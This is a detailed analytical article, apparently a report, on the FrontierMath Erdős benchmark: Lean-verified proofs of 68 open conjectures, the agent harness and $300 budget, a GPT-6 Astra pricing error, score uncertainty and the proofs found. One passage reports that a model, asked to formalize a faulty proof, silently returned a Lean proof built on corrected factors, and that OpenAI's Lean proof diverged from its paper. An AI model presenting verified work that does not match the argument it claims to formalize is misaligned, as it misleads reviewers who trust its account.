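At least two of the 68 conjectures are false, so if the benchmark accepted only proofs, no model could score above 66. Bloom set up three conjectures from problem 508, and at most one can be true because each gives a different number of colours for the plane. Since the benchmark also accepts disproofs, a model that proved the answer to be 7 could resolve all three by proving one and disproving the other two.

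Disproofs have already affected the scores. In its benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74, the conjecture about almost bipartite graphs. It showed that three colours are always enough if the permitted number of deletions, f(n), grows slowly enough. A checker for finite objects could not have graded this result, because the result covers every graph of a certain kind.

Even under these rules, a conjecture cannot be solved if it is independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that they allow neither a proof of it nor a proof of its negation. The best-known example of independence is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets and is independent of the usual axioms of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom note that any of their conjectures could in principle be independent of Lean's axioms, and they mention this possibility specifically for problem 508. A mathematician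 who proved that a famous conjecture was independent would have settled its status, but the proof would earn no credit on the benchmark because it would neither prove nor disprove the conjecture.

For some of the 68, independence would reveal the answer. A whole number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8 = 2³ and 9 = 3². Problem 364 says that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. If this were false, three such numbers would exist, and simple arithmetic would be enough to disprove the conjecture. So if the conjecture were independent, it would have to be true.

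### The price of a formal proof

Requiring Lean means that a model must formalize its proof as well as find it, and formalizing can be the larger job. An OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of prose, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to one deep theorem that the paper could cite but that was missing from Mathlib.

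A model could therefore find a correct solution to one of the 68 conjectures and still score zero. Two models with equally good ideas could also get different scores if one is better at Lean or happens to choose an argument that Mathlib covers well. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

Results on the 100 audited statements give some idea of how hard formal proof is even when the problem has already been solved. Claude Opus 5 did best among the systems tested, proving 68 of them with access to Lean tools. At least four of the other 32 were impossible to prove as written, which leaves up to 28 failures on statements that mathematicians already knew to be true. The models may not have received the known proofs, so the failures may be due to the mathematics as well as to Lean.

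Company announcements often separate finding a result from formalizing it. According to the OpenAI statement that thezvi reproduces, the model formalized the ten results of August 2026 only after finding them, and the $2,000 figure covers only the finding. In the benchmark, the $300 budget for each conjecture has to cover both.

Requiring a complete proof or disproof also excludes some valuable mathematics, such as reductions, which connect a conjecture to another open problem. For example, the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture says that starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd always leads to 1. If a model proved that one of the 68 conjectures implies the Collatz conjecture, mathematicians would learn that proving the original conjecture is at least as hard as proving Collatz. Adamczewski and Bloom say that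 such a result would often be considered the definitive word on a problem, but it receives no credit here. Partial progress, such as a better lower bound for problem 1 that falls short of the conjecture, also receives no credit.

### A valid proof and a correct explanation

A formal proof guarantees that a theorem is true, but not that a written explanation of the proof is correct. This became an issue when OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof as its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The theorem in the Lean proof came almost unchanged from Google DeepMind's library, so it predated the solution. But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not follow the paper's argument.

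Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation and its first m derivatives, does not match the Lean code. The paper's bound uses the first m + 4 derivatives of the input function, while the closest Lean theorems are weaker because they require m + 5. Both proofs sum infinitely many terms, but the terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency in the paper and like the inverse fourth power in the Lean code. An estimate involving the fluid's pressure also has a different bound and a different proof in the Lean code.

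To show why this matters, the three mathematicians gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The statement is true, but the proof incorrectly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

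Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof cannot be used to confirm OpenAI's paper. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

This kind of mismatch can't change a score on FrontierMath Erdős, because the benchmark grades the Lean proof and ignores any explanation. But it matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the solutions. Bloom has written informal accounts of those Astra found, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as placeholders until experts prepare full papers. In their account of problem 74, they say the argument appears to work when f(n) is about log n / log log n. The Lean theorem establishes only that some suitable f exists, so the more precise claim still depends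 on people reading the argument correctly.

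## One attempt: tools, money and time

Finding a proof and writing it in Lean for Comparator to check can take a model most of a day. The harness gives every model the same tools and stops the attempt once the model has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

### Inside the harness

A language model by itself only produces text, so the harness runs commands for it in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and a command, the harness returns the result, and the model reads it before writing the next command. Adamczewski and Bloom built their loop with Inspect, a model-testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

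The commands run in an isolated computing environment with a command line, a text editor, Lean and Mathlib. It also has the computer algebra system SageMath, and Python with libraries for symbolic and high-precision calculation. A model working on problem 1 might use Python to search for small sets with distinct subset sums, notice a pattern, and write a lemma about it in Lean. Lean either accepts the lemma or returns an error message that points to the faulty step. For a long proof, the model can first write a skeleton and mark each gap with the word "sorry", which Lean provisionally accepts. The model can then check that the pieces fit together before it fills the gaps. Comparator rejects any proof that still depends on a "sorry".

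Some of the tools are meant for long attempts. The model can hand part of the work to a subagent, a separate session that does one task and returns the result. It can also keep a to-do list and store notes in persistent memory. Notes are useful because a model can only process a limited amount of text at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists that model's limit as 1,050,000 tokens, and a long attempt can produce several times as many.

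The environment has no network access, but the model can search the source files of 476,000 pure-mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv, dated up to 2022. This archive lacks most of Erdős's own papers, which predate arXiv's opening in 1991, and anything written after 2022. A model may have learned the contents of a missing paper in training, but it can't look up the exact statement of a theorem in it.

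Another tool shows the model how much time and money it has left. A failed idea or faulty proof uses some of both, but the attempt continues until Comparator accepts a proof or the model reaches a limit.

### Whether the extra tools help

Subagents, memory and the paper archive did not raise accuracy in the one experiment that tested them on this kind of task. For *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski ran three models on a random sample of 100 of the 492 integer-sequence conjectures, with $200 for each conjecture. The basic agent had only the command line, the text editor and the budget gauge. A second version added the archive's 476,000 papers. A third replaced the simple loop with the one that offers subagents, memory and a to-do list, and had longer instructions. The nine scores ranged from 28% to 41%. With only 100 conjectures, each score has a standard error of between 4 and 5 percentage points,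 so a small benefit could have gone undetected.

AlphaProof Nexus, a much more elaborate system, did worse. It kept a population of unfinished proofs, which some subagents modified and others ranked, while a specialized prover worked on individual gaps. It resolved 9% of the 492 conjectures, compared with 22% to 30% for ordinary language models with the basic agent. The average cost per resolved conjecture was similar, at roughly $10 or less. *OEIS Open* interprets the results as a reason to give a model simple tools and let it decide how to use them. But AlphaProof Nexus relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so newer models may explain part of the difference.

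These findings may not carry over to the Erdős conjectures. For 47% of the OEIS conjectures, the sequence's entry lists no links or references, so the archive may have held little of use, whereas most of the 68 benchmark conjectures have a literature going back decades. Notes and to-do lists should also matter more in an attempt that lasts 15 hours than in one that succeeds for a few dollars. Adamczewski and Bloom kept the extra tools in case future models make better use of them.

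### Why an open problem needs a stopping rule

An attempt at an open conjecture ends naturally only when a proof is accepted, unlike an attempt at a test question with a known answer, which ends when the model gives its answer. Until then, the model can always try another idea, with no guarantee that any will work. If the conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved in Lean, the search could go on forever, so someone has to decide in advance when to stop it.

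A failure then means only that the model did not resolve the conjecture within that limit, and more money might have been enough. In *OEIS Open*, the share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending and had not levelled off at $200. Extrapolating from the random sample, Adamczewski expected the best models to resolve about 216 of the 492 conjectures at $200 per conjecture, compared with the 147 that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved at $50.

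Any score on open problems is a score at a particular budget. Epoch AI reported Astra's result as about 3% "in this scaffold, at this budget". Models' failures are comparable if every model has the same limit, but whether limits are the same depends on the unit used to measure them.

### Dollars, tokens, hours and attempts

FrontierMath: Open Problems limits tokens instead of dollars. According to Epoch AI, each run at the July 2026 launch could produce up to one million output tokens, and each model had four runs per problem. The models could also search the web.

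A token limit has the advantage of staying the same when a company changes its prices, but it counts a token from a large, expensive model the same as one from a small, cheap model. OpenAI charges $50 for a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra and $20 for a million from GPT-5.6 Sol. A limit on output also doesn't count input, which is a large expense for an agent. At each step the harness sends the model the conversation so far, and the company charges for reading it again, though at a reduced rate for text it has recently processed ($1 per million tokens for Astra). Once the conversation has grown to 500,000 tokens, each further command costs about $0.50 in input, so 200 short commands cost about $100.

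Time limits have a different weakness, because the amount of work a model can do in an hour depends on how fast the company's servers are and whether the model runs several subagents at once. In this benchmark, the 72-hour limit is mostly a backstop to the $300 budget. Astra's two counted resolutions, of problems 74 and 126, cost $218 in 15 hours and $247 in 16 hours, or about $15 an hour. At that rate, $300 lasts 20 hours. Only a model that spends less than about $4.17 an hour would reach the time limit first.

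The number of attempts also affects the result. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem in one run, it has a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, chance of solving it at least once in four independent runs. Repeated runs also show how much of a result was luck. But if the total budget is fixed, more runs mean shorter ones. If finding and formalizing a proof takes at least $200, a single $300 attempt might succeed, but four $75 attempts would all fail. Four runs suit FrontierMath: Open Problems, where Epoch AI records which problems AI has solved and does not report percentage scores for individual systems. FrontierMath Erdős does report these scores and gives each model one attempt.

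A dollar limit counts both input and output, and it allows a cheap model to make up for its weaknesses by running longer. It also reflects a customer's choice, which depends on how much mathematics a given sum will buy. Its main weakness is that companies set the prices. They can change them at any time and may not have announced any for an unreleased model.

### The GPT-6 Astra pricing error

Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI had published its prices, so the harness converted tokens into dollars at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. Attempts that the harness stopped at a recorded $300 had actually used $545 to $572 worth of tokens.

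Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the results by recalculating the cost of every attempt from its token counts and counting a resolution only if it had cost at most $300 at the real prices. This changed the result for one conjecture. Astra had disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but at a cost of $405, so it counts as unsolved in the score. The correction didn't change any failures, since a model that had not succeeded after spending $545 had not succeeded after spending $300 either.

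The size of the error also gives a rough idea of how Astra spent its money. Sol originally cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026). Astra's prices are $10 and $50. The harness therefore underpriced input by a factor of 2 and output by a factor of 5/3. If output made up a share x of the recorded $300, the real cost was

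$300 × (2 − x/3).

A real cost of $545 gives x = 0.55, or about 5.5 million output tokens, and $572 gives x = 0.28, or about 2.8 million. The estimate assumes that Epoch AI used Sol's original prices, which fits the reported ratio of 1.8 to 2.0 between real and recorded costs. Sol's later, lower prices would have given a ratio of 2.5. With the same mix of input and output, a real $300 would buy between 1.5 and 3 million output tokens, compared with one million in a run on FrontierMath: Open Problems.

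The correction works as far as money is concerned, because it credits Astra only with what it had achieved by the time it had spent $300, the other models' limit. This was possible because the stand-in price was too low. If it had been too high, the harness would have stopped attempts before Astra had actually spent $300, and no recalculation could have shown what it would have done next.

The correction can't undo the effect of the budget gauge, which used the wrong prices throughout. When Astra had actually spent $300, the gauge showed about $140 left. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the model paced its work accordingly and might have behaved differently with the true figure. If it had seen less money left, it might have stopped exploring and started formalizing sooner. That could have brought the disproof of problem 1 under $300, but it could also have made Astra abandon an approach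 that needed more time. *OEIS Open* has a similar caveat about using a run with a large budget to estimate the score at a smaller one.

The two counted resolutions probably didn't depend on the error, because Astra also resolved problems 74 and 126 in every additional attempt that reached a verdict, always for less than $300 and once for as little as $47. Those attempts had larger budgets or other settings, so they don't show exactly what would have happened with a correct gauge. It is harder to judge whether the error made Astra miss a third resolution. Its other disproof of problem 1 cost $1,384, which suggests that finishing within $300 would have been difficult.

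The corrected score is good evidence that Astra could resolve some of these conjectures for $300, when the other four models resolved none. It is weaker evidence of exactly how many Astra would resolve with an accurate gauge. Epoch AI would have had to discard the run and pay for another to find that out. According to its page for the benchmark, Epoch AI now applies the same correction to any model whose prices were unpublished at the time of testing. Those models' scores will be comparable in cost, but their gauges may again be wrong.

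### What a run costs, and what a price cut changes

A full run covers 68 conjectures at up to $300 each, so it costs at most $20,400. Failed attempts account for nearly all of the cost, because a model that fails normally spends its whole budget. The four models that resolved nothing used up the budget on every conjecture, so each of their runs cost about $20,400.

Astra's run comes to 66 × $300 + $218 + $247 = $20,265, which matches the roughly $20,000 that Adamczewski and Bloom report. But this counts each failure as if it had stopped at $300. If 65 attempts used between $545 and $572 each, and the disproof of problem 1 used $405, the tokens were worth a total of $36,000 to $38,000.

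The $300 ceiling is fixed, so when token prices fall, a model can do more work before reaching it. If a token costs p dollars, $300 buys 300/p tokens. After a 20% price cut, it buys 300/(0.8p), or 25% more.

OpenAI made such a cut in November 2026, when it priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra for both input and output, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Cuts to existing models are an even clearer case, because the model itself stays the same. In July, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported a cut of roughly 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. On 21 August, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported cuts for Sol of 20% for input and a third for output.

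| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Output tokens for $300, if all of it goes on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original price | $1.00 | $6.00 | 50 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reduced price | $0.20 | $1.20 | 250 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, original price | $5.00 | $30.00 | 10 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reduced price | $4.00 | $20.00 | 15 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | 6 million |
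| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | 7.5 million |

A lower price can therefore raise a score without any improvement in the model. In one of its additional attempts, GPT-6 Astra proved problem 548 for $363, which is over the limit. The same tokens would cost $290 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, within the limit.

A modest price cut probably has a small effect on average. If the trend in *OEIS Open* held at these budgets, 25% more tokens would add about one percentage point to a score, and the fivefold increase for Luna would add seven. Nobody has measured this trend for the Erdős conjectures. Each of those conjectures is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so resolving one more would noticeably raise the score.

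Sol's lower price was also a temporary promotion, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page. The benchmark's rules refer to each model's standard prices, so it is not entirely clear how to treat a promotional one. If the harness used the promotional price, the same model could have a larger token budget during the promotion than after it.

When tokens get cheaper, a score can rise without the model becoming better at mathematics. The rise still reflects a real gain for customers, because $300 buys more mathematics than before. Anyone with the token counts can separate the two effects by calculating what a new model's resolutions would have cost at the old prices. The adjusted score would still include gains from using fewer tokens, as it should. For example, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than its predecessor on an internal test of professional work while producing 22% fewer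 output tokens.

### Is $300 enough?

A small budget lets Epoch AI test many models. New ones appear every few weeks, and a research group can afford a run at $20,400. The two versions of *OEIS Open* have similar ceilings, at $24,600 for all 492 conjectures ($50 each) and $20,000 for the sample of 100 ($200 each). If the Erdős benchmark allowed $10,000 per conjecture, one run could cost $680,000, and few outsiders could afford to repeat it. At the present limit, a university group could use the published harness to check a result or test a model that Epoch AI has left out. The limit per problem isn't unusually low for automated work of this kind, since Tsoukalas and colleagues reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem for their search of Erdős problems.

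An AI company may spend far more than $300 on a problem it cares about, as OpenAI did with the Millennium Prize Problems. A model that fails at $300 might succeed with a hundred times as much, so a low score does not show that its developer could not use it to solve a conjecture. The $300 also covers only the use of the model. Commenting on OpenAI's August results, thezvi argued that the cost of a solution should include part of what it cost to develop the model.

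The limit also penalizes models that formalize slowly. Suppose two models find the same argument after spending $200. One needs another $90 to write it in Lean and the other needs $150. The first resolves the conjecture for $290, and the second runs out of money before it finishes formalizing its correct proof. With a larger budget, both models would get the point, though the slower one would still spend more.

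The $300 limit seems to prevent Astra from reaching some solutions it could otherwise find. Astra's two counted resolutions used 73% and 82% of the limit, whereas successes in *OEIS Open* under a $50 limit cost between $6 and $10 on average. Other solutions would probably need slightly more than $300, and Astra did resolve three more conjectures at higher cost.

Epoch AI could address this by setting a higher limit and recording how much each model had spent when it resolved a conjecture. A single run at $3,000 per conjecture would then give approximate scores for $300, $1,000 and $3,000. The $300 and $1,000 scores would have the same weakness as Astra's corrected score, because the gauge would show the model that it had more to spend. The run could cost up to $204,000 per model.

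## What the scores show and how uncertain they are

On 1 September 2026 Epoch AI published scores for five models under the standard limits. The pre-release GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 2.9%, which Epoch AI rounds to 3%. It disproved problem 74 and proved problem 126. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none.

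No official score after the first round is known. As of late November, Epoch AI's list of its math publications, *AI in math*, had no post about one. However, Epoch AI promised to test new models and put the results on the benchmark's page, so a score could appear there without an announcement. Several newer models were out by then. Zvi, in *AI #195*, mentions Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and two Google models, Neon and Hydrogen. The first round included no Google model, and its Astra score is for the pre-release version.

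OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level of the original FrontierMath, so its score of 3% here does not mean that it is weak at mathematics. Tier 4 problems have known answers, and their solutions do not have to be written in Lean.

### How precise 2 out of 68 is

The error bars on Epoch AI's page for the benchmark extend one standard error above and below the score. The standard error estimates how far a score typically lies from a model's underlying success rate, if one thinks of the 68 conjectures as random draws from a large supply of similar ones. For a success rate p on n conjectures, the usual formula is

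√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 2/68 and n = 68 it gives 2.0 percentage points, so the bar runs from 0.9% to 5.0%.

A bar of one standard error normally contains the true rate about two times in three. Researchers often double the bar to get a 95% interval, but that doesn't work here because there are only two successes. The doubled bar would run from about −1% to 7%, and a success rate can't be negative.

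An exact calculation avoids this problem and gives a 95% interval of 0.36% to 10.2%. A model whose true rate was at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of resolving two or more of the 68 conjectures, and one at the upper end would have a 2.5% chance of resolving two or fewer. The upper end is almost thirty times the lower.

Epoch AI concluded that AI breakthroughs of this kind are "real but still fairly uncommon", and that conclusion holds despite the uncertainty about the success rate. Lean accepted both proofs, so the successes are real whatever the true rate is, and even at a rate of 10% the model would fail on nine conjectures out of ten. But a forecast of how many conjectures Astra would resolve on another similar list could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

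### What a score of zero rules out

For the other four models, which resolved none of the 68 conjectures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if their true rate were certain to be 0%. The exact calculation gives a more sensible range of 0% to about 5%, because a model with a true rate of 5.3% would still have a 2.5% chance of resolving none. A model with a true rate of 2.9%, the same as Astra's score, would resolve none about 13% of the time.

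All the models attempted the same conjectures, so one can also compare them conjecture by conjecture. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both failed on 66 of the 68, so those results don't show which is better. On the other two, Astra succeeded and Sol failed. If the two models were equally good, each of these disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split this lopsided would occur half of the time, since two tosses are as likely to match as to differ (p = 0.5). This does not mean that there is a 50% chance that the models are equally good.

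A difference is usually considered statistically significant when p is below 0.05. If one model resolves no conjectures, the other must resolve at least six to meet that standard, since five gives p = 0.06 and six gives p = 0.03. A model therefore needs a score of about 9% for this test alone to distinguish it from a model that scores zero.

The test is even less useful for ranking the four models that scored 0%. They may differ greatly in ability, but all the conjectures were too hard for them at this budget. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of the conjectures in *OEIS Open*, which are easier.

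Other evidence does favour Astra. In September, Epoch AI reported scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. More direct evidence comes from Astra's further attempts on the Erdős conjectures.

### The additional attempts

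Adamczewski and Bloom list every resolution from Epoch AI's additional attempts with Astra as well as from the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
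| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Besides these five conjectures, Astra attempted 56 others two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and resolved none of them. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

Astra's repeated successes on problems 74 and 126 make it unlikely that its score was a fluke. They also strengthen the comparison with the other models. On problem 74, Astra has five successes and Sol has one failure, leaving out Astra's benchmark run because its success is what drew attention to the problem. If the two models were equally good at the problem, each of the six attempts would be equally likely to be the one that failed, so the chance that it was Sol's would be 1/6. On problem 126, Astra has three further successes and Sol has one failure, which gives 1/4. The chance that both failures would be Sol's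 is therefore 1/24, or about 4%. The same calculation applies to each of the other three models.

This is better evidence than the coin tosses, although some of Astra's attempts had a different setup or a larger budget. The larger budgets probably mattered little, because every success on these two problems cost less than $300. But the calculation shows only that Astra is better at these two conjectures, and nobody repeated the other models' attempts to see whether they might do better on another run.

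Problem 548 shows how luck can affect a result. In the benchmark run, Astra spent at least $545 on it because of the pricing error and still failed. In another attempt, it found and formalized a proof for $363. The setup may have differed, but a shortage of money cannot explain the failure. The budget may have mattered more for problem 571, since the only success cost $617, more than was available to any attempt in the benchmark run.

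Costs varied widely even on problems that Astra resolved in every run. The most expensive disproof of problem 74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest. This variation affects the score when spending is capped. Four of the six disproofs of problem 74 and two of the four proofs of problem 126 cost less than $200. If Astra worked the same way under a $200 limit, it would resolve an average of about 1.2 of these two conjectures per run (4/6 + 2/4) instead of two.

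Astra's five successes out of 68 conjectures (7.4%) should not be treated as its score, because they include any conjecture it resolved at least once in up to six attempts, whereas the other models had one attempt at each. The attempts also had different budgets and setups, and one disproof of problem 1 took 84 hours and exceeded both the time and spending limits. The success rates in the table add up to about 3.2 conjectures (2/4 + 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3), which gives a fairer idea of what a single, well-funded run might achieve.

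Despite the 172 failures, Astra may be able to resolve some of the remaining conjectures. If it had a one-in-three chance of resolving a particular conjecture, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. Adamczewski and Bloom hope that someone will systematically measure how the number of resolutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

### What Astra proved

To disprove problem 74, Astra had to show that three colours are enough to colour any graph whose finite pieces are close enough to bipartite. Its argument first reduces the question to finite graphs, because three colours are enough for a whole graph if they are enough for every finite piece of it.

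A finite graph is bipartite exactly when it has no odd cycle, meaning a closed loop with an odd number of edges, such as a triangle. The argument removes a few edges to destroy the shortest odd cycles, then a few more to destroy somewhat longer ones, and continues until none are left and two colours are enough. It then restores the edges in reverse order. Some restored edges join two vertices of the same colour, so the argument recolours part of the graph with a third colour. The difficulty is controlling where the third colour appears, so that the colouring can still be repaired at the next step without a fourth.

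Problem 126 is about the prime factors of sums. Take the set {1, 3, 5}. The sums of two different members are 4, 6 and 8, and the only primes that divide them are 2 and 3. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that for any set of n positive whole numbers, the number of such primes is at least a constant times log n. Erdős later asked for a proof that this minimum must grow faster than log n. Astra proved that it is at least a constant times √n, which grows much faster. Ignoring the constants, this raises the lower bound for a set of a million numbers from about 14 to 1,000. The true minimum may be higher, but the set of whole numbers from 1 to n shows that it is at most about n/log n.

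Astra sometimes solved the same problem in different ways. Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The three for problem 126 gave lower bounds of n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), up to constants. The two disproofs of problem 1 seemed to be essentially the same. These judgments are first impressions, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that deciding whether two proofs are really different is partly subjective.

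The proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is short enough to outline in full. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. The conjecture says that if a graph has n vertices, with n at least k, and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges, it contains every tree with k vertices. This threshold cannot be lowered. A graph made of separate clusters of k − 1 vertices, with every pair inside a cluster joined, has exactly (k − 2)n/2 edges, but no cluster is large enough to contain a tree with k vertices.

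Astra's proof counts a set of combinations in two ways. Each combination is an ordering of the graph's vertices together with one marked vertex joined by an edge to the first vertex in the ordering.

- Each vertex comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and the number of possible marks is then the number of edges at that vertex. Adding up over all vertices counts every edge twice, so a graph with m edges has 2m(n − 1)! combinations.
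- An argument by induction shows that the number of combinations is at most C + (k − 2)n!. Here C counts the combinations in which the vertices from the start of the list up to the mark contain a copy of the tree, with a chosen vertex of the tree in first place.

If the graph contains no copy of the tree, C is zero. Then 2m(n − 1)! is at most (k − 2)n!, and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m at most (k − 2)n/2. So a graph with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain the tree.

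For problem 1, Astra showed that the largest member of a set of n numbers with distinct subset sums can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, which disproves Erdős's conjecture. It built the sets from a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero. The proof does not establish how large n must be for a given fraction, but Bloom thinks a little more work could probably supply this.

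Problem 571 concerns the maximum number of edges that a graph with n vertices can have without containing a given bipartite graph. For some bipartite graphs, this maximum grows roughly like n^1.5. Astra proved that every rational exponent that is at least 1 and less than 2 occurs for some bipartite graph. Bloom considers this the most difficult of the five solutions and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to the many special cases they had already proved.

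### The cost of a resolution

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a resolution costs roughly $10,000 on average, which is $300 per attempt divided by a 3% success rate. This is consistent with the cost of the run, $20,265 for two resolutions, or $10,133 each. Astra actually spent more than that because of the pricing error. Counting all of its spending, and the disproof of problem 1 as a third resolution, gives a similar cost of $12,000 to $13,000 per resolution.

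The estimated cost per resolution is as uncertain as the score it depends on. It would be about $3,000 at a success rate of 10.2% and more than $80,000 at 0.36%.

The $10,000 figure is an average that spreads the cost of 66 failures over two successes, so it isn't the price of settling a particular conjecture. The successful attempts cost an average of $159 on problem 74 and $211 on problem 126, while no amount that Epoch AI tried was enough for most of the others. Running the same model again would mostly mean paying for the same two results.

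A new result therefore costs more. The additional attempts cost about $180,000 to $200,000, depending on how one values the benchmark run, and produced only two resolutions that the benchmark run had not produced at any price (problems 548 and 571). That is at least $90,000 per new result. Epoch AI was not trying to minimize the cost of finding results, so a better-planned search might cost less.

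Failed attempts account for nearly all of the $220,000. The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566 in total, or about 2%. If Epoch AI had announced only the cheapest success on each of the five conjectures, it could have reported a total of $1,586. OpenAI's figure of roughly $2,000 in August also counted only successes.

In other tests, higher spending also led to more solutions, but at a steeply rising price. In a test of ten research problems in October, First Proof (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven correctly for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate harness built on Astra, answered nine for $1,888. The two extra solutions cost over $900 each, compared with about $5 for each of Astra's seven. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that AlphaProof Nexus's success rates on the harder Erdős problems also rose with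 spending but remained low.

The First Proof prices also help put the $10,000 in perspective, but they can't show how much of the difference in cost comes from harder mathematics and how much from formalization. The First Proof problems had known human solutions of at most 12 pages, and the systems answered in ordinary prose, whereas the Erdős conjectures were unsolved and the models had to write their solutions in Lean.

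### A percentage of what?

The standard error and the exact interval are calculated as if the 68 conjectures were a random sample, but Bloom picked them deliberately, so the 2.9% that Astra resolved is not an estimate of its success rate on any larger population of problems. Another mathematician would have produced a different list, and Astra's score on it could fall outside the interval even if every calculation above is right.

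The uncertainty is smaller for someone interested only in these 68 conjectures, because it then depends on how much the score would change if the same model took the test again. In Epoch AI's attempts, Astra always resolved problems 74 and 126 for less than $300 and never resolved any other conjecture for that amount. A second run would probably score 2 out of 68 again, or perhaps 3 with some luck.

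The date of the selection also lowered the scores. Bloom chose from problems that were still open in August, so the list leaves out any that AI had already solved. An internal version of Astra had just solved problems 146 and 183. Both were famous, and many attempts to solve them had failed, so he might well have included them if he had made the list a few months earlier. If he had, and if Astra had managed to formalize its solutions for less than $300 each, its score would have been 4 out of 70, or 5.7%. The selection date also lowered the older models' scores, since the list contains only problems that nobody had managed to solve with them.

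Some of the 68 conjectures are related, which makes the score less stable than it would be if they were all separate. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. Problem 30 is to find how large such a set can be among the numbers from 1 to N, and problem 773 is the same question for sets of square numbers. If one new idea settled all seven, Astra's score would rise from 2.9% to 13.2%. In the extreme case where a model always resolves either all seven or none, the standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points, and the 68 conjectures are only as informative as about 42 unrelated ones.

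Problem 508, about colouring the plane, counts as three conjectures, so a model that found the number of colours needed could gain 4.4 percentage points, more than Astra's whole score. A model could also earn credit for partial progress, which the benchmark normally ignores. If it proved that five colours are not enough, it would disprove one of the three conjectures and gain 1.5 points, even though the answer could still be six or seven.

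The two parts of problem 713 also count separately. Both are closely related to problem 571, which asks whether every rational exponent occurs. The second part of 713 asks whether all exponents that occur are rational. These counting choices have hardly affected the scores so far. If one counts numbered problems instead of conjectures, Astra resolved 2 out of 65, or 3.1%.

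## Why an open problem resists contamination

Astra's two resolutions are evidence of mathematical ability only if it worked out the proofs itself instead of recalling them from its training data. A test with an answer key can rarely settle this, because the answers exist and may have got online. Adamczewski and Bloom rule it out with a short argument:

1. A model can repeat a solution from memory only if the solution existed before its training ended.
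2. In August 2026 nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 conjectures.
3. So a model whose training ended before then cannot have memorised one.

The benchmark has little other protection. Epoch AI describes it as an ordinary public benchmark with "no strong guards against data contamination", and plans to monitor how much of an issue contamination becomes.

### How well the argument holds

The first step is true almost by definition, but only for complete solutions. A model may have memorised papers that contain most of a solution.

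The way FrontierMath Erdős grades answers also limits the effect of contamination. A model that has picked up somewhere that a conjecture is false gets no credit unless it produces a complete disproof in Lean, whereas a test with an answer key gives full credit for repeating a correct number the model has already seen.

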